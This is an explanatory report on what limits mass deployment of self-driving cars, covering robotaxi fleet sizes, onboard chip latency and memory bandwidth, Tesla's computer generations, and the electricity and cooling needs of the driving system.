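# Self-driving cars as a mass product: onboard computing, batteries and approval rules as limits on deployment

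## What would mass deployment of self-driving cars take?

A self-driving car uses sensors and computers in place of a human driver. Early versions raced in competitions that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held between 2004 and 2007. The main commercial form today is the robotaxi, a taxi with no driver. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American fleet, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run large Chinese ones. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...").

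That is still a very small part of the world's driving. There are more than 1.6 billion passenger cars worldwide, according to InsideEVs' *Autonomous Driving Tech Is Power-Hungry. Can Modern EVs Really Handle It?*, which means more than 100,000 ordinary cars for every robotaxi. Three possible explanations for the gap are that the onboard computer is too slow or uses too much electricity, that batteries store too little energy per kilogram, and that approval rules keep the cars off the road. Judging any of them requires knowing what the car's computer has to do.

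### From sensor to brake

A self-driving car repeats a chain of steps many times a second. Suppose a cyclist is riding along a row of parked cars. Cameras record the scene in detail but work much less well in fog, snow or darkness. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, which gives distance and speed in almost any weather. Lidar does the same with laser light and builds a three-dimensional picture. In a step called perception, software then turns these signals into a description of the surroundings, such as a bicycle 20 metres ahead moving at 15 kilometres an hour. At the same time, the car works out its own position. Satellite positioning updates only about every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow by itself, so the software combines it with motion sensors that update every 5 milliseconds.

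The software then predicts where each road user could be over the next few seconds. For example, the cyclist will probably swing out if a car door opens. The software plans a path and a speed that leave enough room, and its control stage converts that plan into a steering angle and a braking force. Small electronic controllers apply them to the wheels.

A fault at any step between sensor reading and control command can kill. In *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020) reviewed five early deaths involving partly automated cars. They attributed the four Tesla crashes to errors in perception (in one, the system mistook a truck for open sky) and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Arizona to a failure to predict what people do. The steps must also finish in time. A car at 40 kilometres an hour covers a metre in 90 milliseconds, so to correct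 its course every metre, it must keep its latency, the delay from sensor reading to control command, within 90 milliseconds.

Some designs replace most of the chain with one large neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. In 2020 Liu and colleagues knew of no real deployment of such an "end-to-end" system. By the end of September 2026 WeRide had delivered more than 100,000 of them for driver assistance, according to its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The single network still has to do the same work as the chain, but it is harder to tell which step went wrong.

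### Assistance and self-driving

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, distinguishes driver assistance from self-driving by what the human still has to do, on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some situations, but a human must take over when prompted. At Level 4, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within stated conditions. No human is ready to take over, so the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. A Level 5 system would do the same on any road a person could drive.

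The SAE scale measures who is responsible for the driving, so it is a poor guide to how well a car drives. A Level 2 car may go for hours without a correction, but it is still Level 2 because somebody has to watch it. Carmakers also use labels that SAE does not, such as "Level 2++" for hands-free driving from one address to another. According to InsideEVs, the American carmaker Rivian plans to start at Level 2++ with its R2 model and says that more chips and software can later raise the system to Level 4. Rivian has yet to show that this works, but if it does, many private cars could become self-driving quite suddenly.

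A Level 4 system is designed to drive only on certain roads, at certain speeds, and in certain weather and places. The industry calls these conditions the system's "operational design domain". In practice, they look like a map with a border that can move outward or inward. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes Waymo expanding its service area in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within one week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) recounts that Waymo stopped taking freeways for more than two months in the middle of 2026, and Fortune reported a second nationwide pause in November.

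A Level 4 car also needs more hardware than a Level 2 car, because it can't rely on a driver as its backup. It needs redundancy, meaning duplicate computers, sensors, brakes or power supplies that take over when the first set fails. Kay Stepper, who heads autonomous driving at the carmaker Lucid, told InsideEVs that its taxis will carry two high-performance computers for this reason, along with backups for power, communications, steering and braking. These backups add cost and weight, and any that stay switched on also use electricity.

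A car can qualify as Level 4 and still receive remote help. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's remote staff assisted its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per hundred rides.

### How large the fleets are

In late October, the Taiwanese technology publisher DIGITIMES reported nearly 6,000 robotaxis in 14 American cities and more than 6,700 in six Chinese ones (*美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元*, 2026), the newest count to cover both leading countries. InsideEVs had reported fewer than 7,000 for the two countries together in the spring. If both counted the same kinds of vehicle, the fleet nearly doubled in about half a year.

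Waymo has about 4,000 of the American cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly out of $5 billion of new debt, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later, about 600 of them in the Middle East. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), which gives no fleet size. Waymo drove about 54 million kilometres in California alone.

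An operator may have very few cars in a city on its list. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg figures from the start of September showing that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 50 each in Houston and Orlando and a few dozen in Denver.

"Mass deployment" has no agreed threshold. One per cent of the world's cars would be 16 million vehicles, more than 1,200 times the American and Chinese robotaxi fleets of October 2026. The research firm Berg Insight forecasts that the number of robotaxis worldwide will grow from 6,500 at the end of 2025 to 1.53 million by 2036 (Malinga, 2026, *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*). Even after that 235-fold growth, robotaxis would equal only about a tenth of one per cent of today's cars. They could still matter a great deal at that number, since each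 does the work of several private cars, but for most cars to drive themselves, the cars people own would have to be self-driving too.

Mass deployment will take time however quickly the technology improves. Replacing 90 per cent of the world's cars would take 19.6 years, according to an estimate by the market research firm Hedges & Company, cited by InsideEVs. Even if every new car sold from tomorrow drove itself, people would still be driving a tenth of the fleet in the mid-2040s.

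### A robotaxi and a private car

Shared taxis and privately owned cars may use the same computer and sensors, but the taxis are driven much more each day. Waymo's half a million rides a week, spread over 4,000 cars, come to about 18 rides per car per day, and WeRide reports 21 for its cars in China. Dividing Waymo's California mileage by the fleet that Bloomberg found in San Francisco and Los Angeles suggests that each car drives roughly 170 miles a day. Hubbard finds that nearly half of the company's miles in the state carry no passenger. Stepper thinks a robotaxi could work 23 hours a day. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study described by InsideEVs assumed that private cars are driven for one hour a day.

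The energy a self-driving system uses depends on how long it runs. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy that a device drawing one kilowatt, or 1,000 watts, uses in an hour. A system that draws 2 kilowatts, which is high by the standard of newer cars, therefore uses 40 kWh over a 20-hour shift. InsideEVs makes this calculation for the robotaxi that General Motors' former subsidiary Cruise built on the Chevrolet Bolt. Its battery held 60 kWh, so the system would use two-thirds of a full charge, before counting the energy needed to drive. In a private car driven for an hour, the same system uses 2 kWh, a thirtieth of that battery's capacity. The owner would hardly notice on a daily commute, but on a long motorway trip the loss could mean stopping to charge sooner.

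DIGITIMES estimates the 2026 robotaxi business at $700 million in the United States and about $150 million in China. Dividing these figures by the October fleets gives roughly $117,000 per car in America and $22,000 in China. These averages are crude because the fleets grew during the year, but they show how an American operator might absorb the cost of an expensive computer that would be a serious burden to a Chinese one. A private owner has no fares to offset that cost.

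Robotaxis and private cars also need different operating conditions. A taxi company can choose its cities, start with the easy streets, and bring every car back to a depot for cleaning and repair. Someone who buys a car expects to take it on trips across several states, in the rain, with sensors that may not have been cleaned for months. A private car could be sold with Level 4 driving on certain roads only, but the buyer would still need a licence and a steering wheel for the other roads.

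### Hard limits and cost limits

A hard limit caps how many vehicles can run at any price. If a city issues only 500 taxi licences, for example, a 501st taxi cannot work there, whatever its owner would pay. A cost limit only makes each vehicle more expensive or less useful. If the city instead sells a licence to anyone for $5,000, there may be fewer taxis and higher fares than without the fee, but the number of taxis is not capped. A cost limit can still keep a product off the market if the cost exceeds what buyers will pay, but cheaper parts or higher fares can overcome it, which is not true of a hard limit.

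Computing could limit deployment because larger neural networks tend to drive better but need more arithmetic for every decision, and the computer has to fit in a car and survive its heat and vibration. InsideEVs reports that Lucid and Rivian are both working towards driving models with about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Computing would be a hard limit if no chip that fits in a car could run good enough software fast enough. If two chips or a newer one could, carmakers would need to spend more money and provide the electricity and cooling.

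Batteries limit the deployment of self-driving cars by adding cost, but they are not a hard limit, because the cars can recharge. The argument for a hard limit is that a self-driving system uses so much energy that today's batteries cannot supply it and still give the car a useful range, and that a bigger battery adds weight, which itself takes energy to move. A battery's weight depends on its energy density, measured in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). A 60 kWh battery weighs 400 kilograms at 150 Wh/kg and 200 kilograms at 300 Wh/kg. (Energy density is higher for single cells than for the whole pack, which includes the casing, wiring and cooling.) If a taxi loses an extra hour of a 20-hour shift to charging, it works for 19 hours, and its operator needs about 5 per cent more cars to give the same service.

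Approval rules are the most likely of the three to set a hard limit, because a government can refuse permission. China suspended its authorisation for robotaxis for several months after about a hundred of them went out of control in Wuhan, and had restored it by July 2026, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Regulators also tend to grant permission one place at a time. Waymo's reported area in California grew from five counties to 18 after the state's utilities regulator approved an expansion in August, Hubbard notes. The cars must also comply with vehicle law. In the United States, the maker declares that a car meets the federal safety standards and the regulator checks afterwards, with a limited number of exemptions for designs that do not fit the standards. Europe requires an authority to approve the design before sale. Some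 proposals go further and would have regulators certify self-driving cars as they certify airliners, following the design, the testing and each later change. Such a process would be a cost limit if a company with enough money and patience could complete it, and a hard limit if nobody could produce the required proof of safety.

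## Can a car's onboard computer run the software fast enough?

A self-driving car typically needs to make a driving decision within about 100 milliseconds of receiving a camera image, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres in that time, and a car at 120 travels 3.3. If the computer takes a second, the car travels 14 metres at the lower speed or 33 at the higher one before it starts to brake.

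The slowest decisions matter more than the average one. *FALCON* (2026) describes a camera perception network that runs on a small programmable chip and has 100 milliseconds to process each frame. It exceeded that limit on between 0.027 and 0.152 per cent of frames. At ten frames a second, that would mean a late frame every one to six minutes. The slowest frame took 169 milliseconds, 69 over the limit, which adds about a metre of travel at city speed. Planning software can allow for a delay of that size if its designers know how long the worst delay can be.

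### Why the computer has to be in the car

A self-driving car needs an onboard computer that can drive, because it has to be able to brake for a child even when its mobile connection is slow or missing. A data centre could run a much larger model, but the mobile link to it often adds tens of milliseconds of delay, and more when many phones share a mast. Some tunnels have no link at all. Distance adds less delay. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a computer 500 kilometres away adds only 5 milliseconds for the round trip. Remote help suits decisions that can wait, such as how a stopped taxi should get round a closed lane.

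The cameras also produce too much data to send. Take a car with 14 cameras, each recording 30 frames a second at 5 to 8 million pixels:

14 × 30 × 5 million = 2.1 billion pixels a second

14 × 30 × 8 million = 3.4 billion pixels a second

At 12 bits per pixel, a common format for raw images, the car's cameras produce 25 to 40 gigabits of data a second, or roughly 3 to 5 gigabytes. To send this over an uplink of 100 megabits a second, the car would have to compress it by a factor of 250 to 400, which takes time and discards detail.

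Inside the car, this stream is manageable, since five gigabytes a second is less than 2 per cent of what NVIDIA's current car chip, Thor, can read from its memory. Driving models also use far fewer pixels than the cameras could supply. Alpamayo 1, the released version of NVIDIA's model, takes images from four cameras ten times a second (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*). The Chinese carmaker XPeng uses seven cameras at 12 frames a second. Its software condenses each block of 32 by 32 pixels into a single token, according to *TuringPAI* (2026), by the company's foundation model team. A token is the unit in which such a model handles information, for example a patch of an image or a piece of a word. Most of the delay arises when the neural network processes those tokens.

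### Why peak speed misleads

Makers advertise car chips by their TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. NVIDIA (2025) lists 254 for its older Orin chip and 1,000 for Thor. The gain in speed when running a driving model can be much smaller than this roughly fourfold difference.

A chip's quoted speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Thor can do 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4), because shorter numbers need less circuitry. The two speeds are easy to confuse, and *ParkSense* (2026) lists 2,000 trillion as the 8-bit speed, double the figure in NVIDIA's document.

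Some makers quote a "sparse" speed, which assumes engineers have set half of the network's parameters to zero in a regular pattern so the chip can skip multiplying by them. An ordinary, "dense" network runs at about half that speed. When Rivian presented its own chip, the RAP1, in December 2025, it quoted 1,600 sparse INT8 TOPS for a computer with two of them, which would be about 800 dense. The same difference may explain why *Characterizing VLA Models* (Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan, 2026) gives Thor's speed as 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) gives it as 250 trillion.

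No chip keeps all of its arithmetic units busy. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) assumes that a robot-control model can use 40 per cent of Orin's 16-bit peak, or about 17 trillion of its 43 trillion operations a second, and describes even this as fairly optimistic.

Memory bandwidth often matters most. A network's parameters sit in memory chips beside the processor, which has to fetch them before it can use them. Vishwanathan and colleagues ran a robot model with 7 billion parameters on the robotics versions of Orin and Thor. Thor had five times the arithmetic speed by their figures, but it ran the model only 1.4 times as fast. Its memory bandwidth is 1.34 times as high, at 273 gigabytes a second against 203, which accounts for nearly all of the gain.

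A simple formula estimates the least time that each step of a model can take:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The lunar rover paper adds up these times for one model on two processors. Thor would need at least 340 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for memory. The RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, is slightly slower at arithmetic by the paper's figures, but its memory bandwidth is 1,792 gigabytes a second, so it would need at least 108 milliseconds. In practice the desktop machine took 225 milliseconds, which shows that real software can be much slower than the calculated minimum.

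*VLA-HWBench* (2026), which timed robot models on small computers after optimising their software, found that memory bandwidth limits only some stages. Inefficient code limits others, and the general-purpose processor limits image preparation. The paper still recommends that hardware designers prioritise bandwidth and a fast general-purpose processor over peak arithmetic speed.

### A model with 10 billion parameters

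Suppose a driving model has 10 billion parameters and stores each one in a single byte. Every pass through the network then reads 10 gigabytes from memory. On Thor, the most it can manage is

273 ÷ 10 = 27 passes a second, or about 37 milliseconds per pass.

More TOPS would not let Thor process tokens faster, because its arithmetic units spend nearly all of the 37 milliseconds per token waiting for data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 20 billion in total, which Thor could finish in 0.02 milliseconds at its 8-bit peak.

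One pass in 37 milliseconds would meet the deadline comfortably, but many of the newest models need a pass for every token of text they write. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images, writes a short piece of reasoning about the scene, and then produces a path for the car. All of its input tokens are available at the start, so it can process thousands of them together while reading its parameters only once. It has to write its reasoning one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter model, writes about 16 tokens per decision. In the worked example, 16 passes take 590 milliseconds, nearly six times the deadline, before the model has planned any path. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) found that token-by-token writing on Thor runs close to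 the memory limit, so this estimate is plausible.

Engineers can shorten this time in several ways. The most direct is to use a smaller model. With 1 billion parameters, the limit rises to 273 passes a second, though the model may drive less well. Another way is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the 10-billion-parameter model shrinks to 5 gigabytes, and its 16 tokens take about 290 milliseconds.

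Quantization can also make a model's output less accurate. XPeng's team tried running its network entirely in 16-bit numbers with NVIDIA's standard software. This cut the time for the vision and language stage from 344 to 180 milliseconds, but the output was badly wrong, scoring 0.68 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match with the original. The team then used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplication, kept higher precision for the sensitive calculations, and rewrote the code to suit the chip. With these changes, the stage took 70 milliseconds and the output scored 0.998.

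Li and colleagues used speculative decoding to reduce the number of passes. A small helper network predicts a block of tokens, and the large model checks the whole block at once. The large model accepted an average of 5.6 tokens per check, so 16 tokens need about three passes. At 4 bits per parameter, the worked example then takes about 55 milliseconds, plus the helper's time.

At each step, Alpamayo 1.5 uses the last four frames from each camera, three of which it already processed at the previous step. Li and colleagues cached the earlier results and reused them, which made the image and input stages more than three times as fast. The cached results are slightly out of date, which at first added about 0.3 metres to the average error in the predicted path. Retraining the part of the model that produces the path removed nearly all of the added error.

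Batching means doing several calculations for each reading of the parameters. It helps when the car needs several possible paths to choose from, but it does not produce the first path any sooner. Alpamayo 1 normally generates separate reasoning for every path. Jeon and colleagues changed it to generate reasoning once and share it among all the paths, and they removed some needless copying of data. Together, the changes cut the time by up to 69 per cent on a desktop machine, with little effect on the variety of the paths.

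### Car chips compared

The table applies the same calculation to four computers. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) gives the bandwidth of Orin and AI4, the computer in Tesla's current cars. Tesla does not publish a TOPS figure for AI4, so the estimate here comes from a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026). HW3 is the computer Tesla fitted before AI4.

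| Computer | Peak 8-bit TOPS | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Most passes per second, 10 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Orin | 254 | about 205 | 20 |
| NVIDIA Thor | 1,000 | 273 | 27 |
| Tesla AI4 | 300–500 (estimate) | about 384 | 38 |
| Tesla HW3 | 144 | about 48 (one-eighth of AI4) | 5 |

AI4 can make more passes than Thor with less than half the TOPS because it uses GDDR6, a fast type of memory made for graphics cards. Thor uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type also found in phones. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) attributes Thor's modest speed on robot models to this memory and contrasts it with the B100, a data-centre processor whose memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second. If AI4's two chips share the 384 gigabytes a second, each could make only about 19 passes.

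Memory capacity matters as well as speed. Each AI4 chip has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold 10 billion parameters at one byte each (10 gigabytes) but not at two bytes each (20 gigabytes). Thor's development kit has 64 gigabytes.

### Measured speeds

Researchers have timed several driving models on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are made for robots and use the same chip families as its car computers. Jetson Thor has the same memory bandwidth as the car version. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) reports tests of two models, SimWAM and DriveWAM, on a Jetson Orin mounted in a vehicle. The table gives each model's latency before and after optimisation.

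| Model | Hardware | Before (ms) | After (ms) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuringPAI-Drive, vision and language stage only | One Orin car chip | 344 | 70 | *TuringPAI* |
| SimWAM | Jetson Orin | 1,710 | 870 | *Trailblazer-F* |
| DriveWAM | Jetson Orin | 5,105 | 3,733 | *Trailblazer-F* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Jetson Thor | 3,770 | 944 | Li and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | 717 | 151 | Li and colleagues |

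On Jetson Thor, the 10-billion-parameter model still takes more than nine times as long as the deadline allows, even after extensive engineering work. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel 13 metres while waiting for it. These results show that a large reasoning model cannot simply be moved from a workstation into a car, but they don't establish what a carmaker's engineers could achieve with a model designed for one chip from the start.

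NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* reports 99 milliseconds and a successful drive through city streets, but the timing comes from a workstation card. Li and colleagues measured 704 milliseconds for the released model before they optimised it, so the 99-millisecond figure probably also depends on software tuning that the public version lacks.

XPeng's model has only 0.65 billion parameters and produces 12 paths a second in a moving car, using one of the two Orin chips on board. The company plans to send it to customers' cars. The 70 milliseconds in the table leave out image preparation and the final planning step. A computer can also start on one frame before finishing the last, so each decision may take longer than a twelfth of a second even at 12 paths a second. *AUGUstus* (2026) reports a latency of 83 milliseconds in a real vehicle. That model produces its path in one go and normally skips the written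 explanation, because an explanation of 166 tokens took about 4.5 seconds.

It is less clear how much worse a small model drives. XPeng's tests compare its network with a version that keeps more image detail, and the two drive about equally well in simulation. Both are small, so the comparison cannot show what a model 15 times the size would add. A large, slow model can still drive badly. In simulations of 100 short drives, Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision rate of 19 per cent before Li and colleagues sped it up and 15 per cent afterwards. The difference could easily be chance, and either rate is far too high for a car with no driver.

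A car might not need to finish its slowest reasoning within 100 milliseconds. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead, so the car always has a path to follow while it waits for the next one, although that path doesn't account for a child who has just stepped into the road. *AutoMoT* (2026) proposes updating the reasoning less often and letting a faster part of the model reuse it for each new steering decision. In its tests, this cut latency from 117 to 37 milliseconds. Taking a second to choose a lane may then be acceptable, as long as the faster part can brake by itself.

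Faster memory will help, though perhaps not enough for the largest models. Vishwanathan and colleagues simulated robot models of up to 100 billion parameters on hypothetical chips with memory bandwidths of 1,000 and 2,180 gigabytes a second. The models ran much faster than on today's chips but still fell short of ten decisions a second. Robot models that write out long reasoning are a demanding case, and nobody has shown that driving requires such a model.

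### Tesla's HW3

Waymo can choose the computer for each new taxi, whereas Tesla has sold millions of cars on the promise that the computer already inside would one day drive them, a forecast that has gone badly wrong.

According to Electrek, Tesla told buyers from 2019 that cars with HW3 had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. It charged up to $15,000 for the software, which it calls Full Self-Driving (FSD). The version most owners use still needs a driver to watch the road. In April 2026, chief executive Elon Musk told investors on a call that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" to run FSD unsupervised. He said the obstacle was memory bandwidth, as HW3 has one-eighth as much as its successor.

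HW3 can read about 48 gigabytes a second from memory, so it could read a 10-gigabyte model fewer than five times a second. Smaller or more heavily quantized models would run faster. Tesla spent years making its software fit HW3, but it has now concluded that no version that fits will be good enough to drive without supervision.

About 4 million cars are affected. Tesla proposes to build "micro-factories" to replace their HW3 computers, but Electrek doubts this will ever happen. Assuming each replacement cost $1,000 in parts and labour, the total would be $4 billion. Tesla could remove the limit HW3 imposes by paying for the replacements, but the limit is permanent for owners whose cars never get a new computer.

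### Is AI4 enough?

Tesla now says that AI4, formerly called HW4, can drive unsupervised. It had also planned an improved version, which is one of two different computers that have been called "AI4.5". In January 2026 Electrek reported that Tesla had quietly begun fitting some Model Y cars with a new computer of that name, apparently with three chips instead of two. In April Musk announced a separate upgrade for 2027, "AI4.1 or AI4 Plus", with twice AI4's memory and about 10 per cent more computing speed and bandwidth. By November he was calling this upgrade AI4.5.

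Tesla has reportedly dropped its planned AI4.5 chip. The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* broke the news on December 2, 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter. Tesla has not confirmed it. According to a fuller summary of the report in Faisal (2026), *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*, Tesla had switched the design to LPDDR5X memory to save energy, and the chip then could not move data fast enough. About ten days before the report, Musk had cut the chip's memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes, explaining that bandwidth made 32 hard to use anyway.

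Tesla's next chip, AI5, has about ten times AI4's raw computing speed and is planned for volume production in April 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw Computing Power* (2026). Tesla plans to use it first in its Optimus humanoid robots and in the data centres where it trains its models. Having cancelled AI4.5, the company is considering whether to adapt AI5 or the later AI6 for cars. Faisal reports that engineers are looking at simpler versions because the existing designs use enough electricity to shorten a car's range. A car version may also need extra safeguards to make it reliable enough, according to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026).

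When an owner asked about waiting for AI5, Musk said "Cars will remain at AI4," which he called "enough to solve superhuman driving."

Some evidence supports this. FSD v15, which Tesla released in November 2026, has about 10 billion parameters, up from about 1 billion, and runs on AI4. The model in the worked example is the same size, and AI4 has enough bandwidth to run such a model many times a second if the software does not write long chains of reasoning. Tesla's robotaxis use the same software. In the summer, the company said that an early version had driven them more than 380,000 miles unsupervised, in six cities, without a serious accident. Musk has said that v15's new display, which generates a live video view of the surrounding road, needs only half of one of the chip's accelerators. If so, AI4 has some spare arithmetic capacity.

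Sceptics reply that Tesla said the same about HW3. Electrek accepts that AI4 is much more capable than HW3, but asks why Tesla was planning an upgrade with twice the memory if AI4 was sufficient. Olivier (2026), in *Tesla : malgré des puces à bout de souffle*, admires FSD v15 but warns that the cars' computing capacity has a limit. The network has just grown tenfold, and it would not fit in AI4's memory if it grew tenfold again.

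Tesla's mileage shows that AI4 can drive without supervision in some places. It is little evidence that AI4 can do so on every road a private owner might use, in any weather. The 380,000 miles are also only about 1 per cent of what Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. The planned upgrade does not prove that AI4 is too slow, since Musk presented it partly as a way to avoid keeping a factory open for an ageing chip. But with the upgrade cancelled, Tesla has no replacement ready if AI4 does turn out to be too slow, and the number of cars that would need new computers grows with every one it sells.

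### The price of memory

AI data centres are buying so much memory that carmakers have to pay more for it. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's AI4 computer now costs twice as much* (2026), Musk blamed memory and storage prices for doubling the cost of AI4.

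Tesla has responded by designing chips with less memory. Besides the cut to AI4.5, it lowered AI6 from 216 to 144 gigabytes and AI5 from 144 to 72, then raised AI5 to 96, according to 박 (2026), in *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설*. Removing memory that a chip is too slow to use does little harm at first, but it limits the size of later models. Quantization saves money as well as time because it reduces the memory a model needs. In tests by Li and colleagues, it cut the requirement for Alpamayo 1.5 from about 32 gigabytes to 18.

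The backup computer in a driverless car needs its own share of this expensive memory. A robotaxi's fares may cover the cost, but Tesla has a harder decision because it fits AI4 to cars whose owners may never pay for the self-driving software. If Tesla leaves out the better computer to save money now, it could have to replace computers again later.

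## How much electricity does the self-driving system use?

The self-driving system in a current robotaxi draws about 1 kilowatt while the car is working, roughly as much as a small fan heater. *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's yearly review of electric cars, collects estimates ranging from several hundred watts to over 1 kilowatt. Public measurements are rare. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (August 2026) describes the company's onboard computer and gives the speed of its custom chips, but not their power draw.

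### Where the power goes

The main computer usually uses more electricity than any other part of the self-driving system. NVIDIA rates the developer kit for its Thor car computer at 350 watts. The robot version, the Jetson Thor module, draws 40 to 130 watts depending on its settings, according to NVIDIA's data sheet. InsideEVs gives Thor's range as 40 to 130 kilowatts, but the unit should be watts, since 130 kilowatts is typical of a car's motor at full power.

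A backup computer can double the system's electricity use. Waymo's two computers each run a full workload all the time, so that either can take over immediately. A backup that stayed on standby until needed would save electricity, but it would have to start up and interpret the traffic while the car was moving.

Sensors use less power. In *From Smarter to Hungrier*, Peltonen (2026) reports laboratory bench measurements of about 42 watts for a long-range lidar, 24 for a stereo camera and 12 for a pair of thermal cameras. A Rivian engineer told InsideEVs that the company's new lidar also uses "tens of watts". Ordinary car cameras and radars typically need only a few watts each.

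The rest of the electricity is lost on the way to the chips or used to remove heat. An electric car's battery supplies several hundred volts, while the electronics run on 12 or 48 volts and the chips on about one volt. Each conversion wastes a few per cent. Pumps and fans carry the heat away, and on a hot day the air conditioning may also be needed.

The table adds up the electricity use of a hypothetical robotaxi. The computer figures are NVIDIA's rating for the Thor kit, which is probably higher than the computer's average use. The other figures are assumptions.

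| Item | Power (watts) |
|---|---|
| Main computer | 350 |
| Backup computer | 350 |
| 13 cameras at 2 watts | 26 |
| 6 radars at 5 watts | 30 |
| 4 lidars at 25 watts | 100 |
| Conversion losses, 7 per cent of the supply | 64 |
| Cooling, mild to hot weather | 50–300 |
| **Total** | **970–1,220** |

The sensors use 156 watts in total. *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification* (2019) uses a similar figure, 150 watts, in an example that also includes 1,000 watts for computing. It warns that researchers may have underestimated the power needed for cooling. In 2020, Liu and colleagues reached a higher total of almost 2,000 watts. They started with a 500-watt computer, added sensors, antennas and storage to pass 1,000 watts, and then duplicated the whole system.

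### Why it all becomes heat

The computer turns all the electricity it uses into heat as current charges and discharges its billions of tiny circuits, unlike a motor, which turns most of its electricity into movement. A computer that draws 1,000 watts therefore gives off 1,000 watts of heat. Lidar and radar send some energy out of the car, but too little to matter.

Suppose the electronics sit in a sealed box and weigh 10 kilograms, mostly aluminium. Warming a kilogram of aluminium by one degree Celsius takes about 900 joules, so 1,000 watts would warm the electronics by nearly 7 degrees a minute. They would go from 25 to 85 degrees in nine minutes. Chips slow down automatically to prevent damage when they get too hot, so a cooling fault could make the car brake late. Waymo connects its computers to the vehicle's liquid cooling so that they can run at full speed in a Phoenix summer.

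Engineers value low power even when electricity is cheap, partly because low-power hardware produces less heat. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) adds that such hardware is often smaller and cheaper.

Electric cars can also power a large computer more easily than petrol cars can. According to Mobility Engineering's *Finding Range Through Compute Efficiency*, a petrol car's 12-volt system can deliver at most about 2.5 kilowatts for everything from headlights to heated seats. The article describes this as too little for the computer in the Chinese carmaker Nio's ET7, which has four Orin chips and draws over 800 watts. That is only about a third of the supply, so a petrol car with a stronger alternator could perhaps manage it. Still, all of today's commercial robotaxis are electric, and the IEA lists their computers' need for a large, steady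 power supply among the reasons.

### Power draw by generation

The server racks in early test vehicles such as *Alice*, built by the California Institute of Technology, drew up to 3.5 kilowatts. In 2023, Mobility Engineering put the computer in Cruise's Bolt at up to 4 kilowatts. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, later gave InsideEVs a range of 1.5 to 3 kilowatts. Cruise said in 2023 that its own chips would cut power use by more than 75 per cent in its next vehicle.

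The self-driving system in Waymo's Jaguar uses about 1 kilowatt, even with 29 cameras and five lidars. Waymo's newest system has 13 cameras, but Abuelsamid thinks it might use about as much electricity. Waymo has increased its raw computing power twentyfold in eight years, which may have offset the electricity saved by using fewer cameras.

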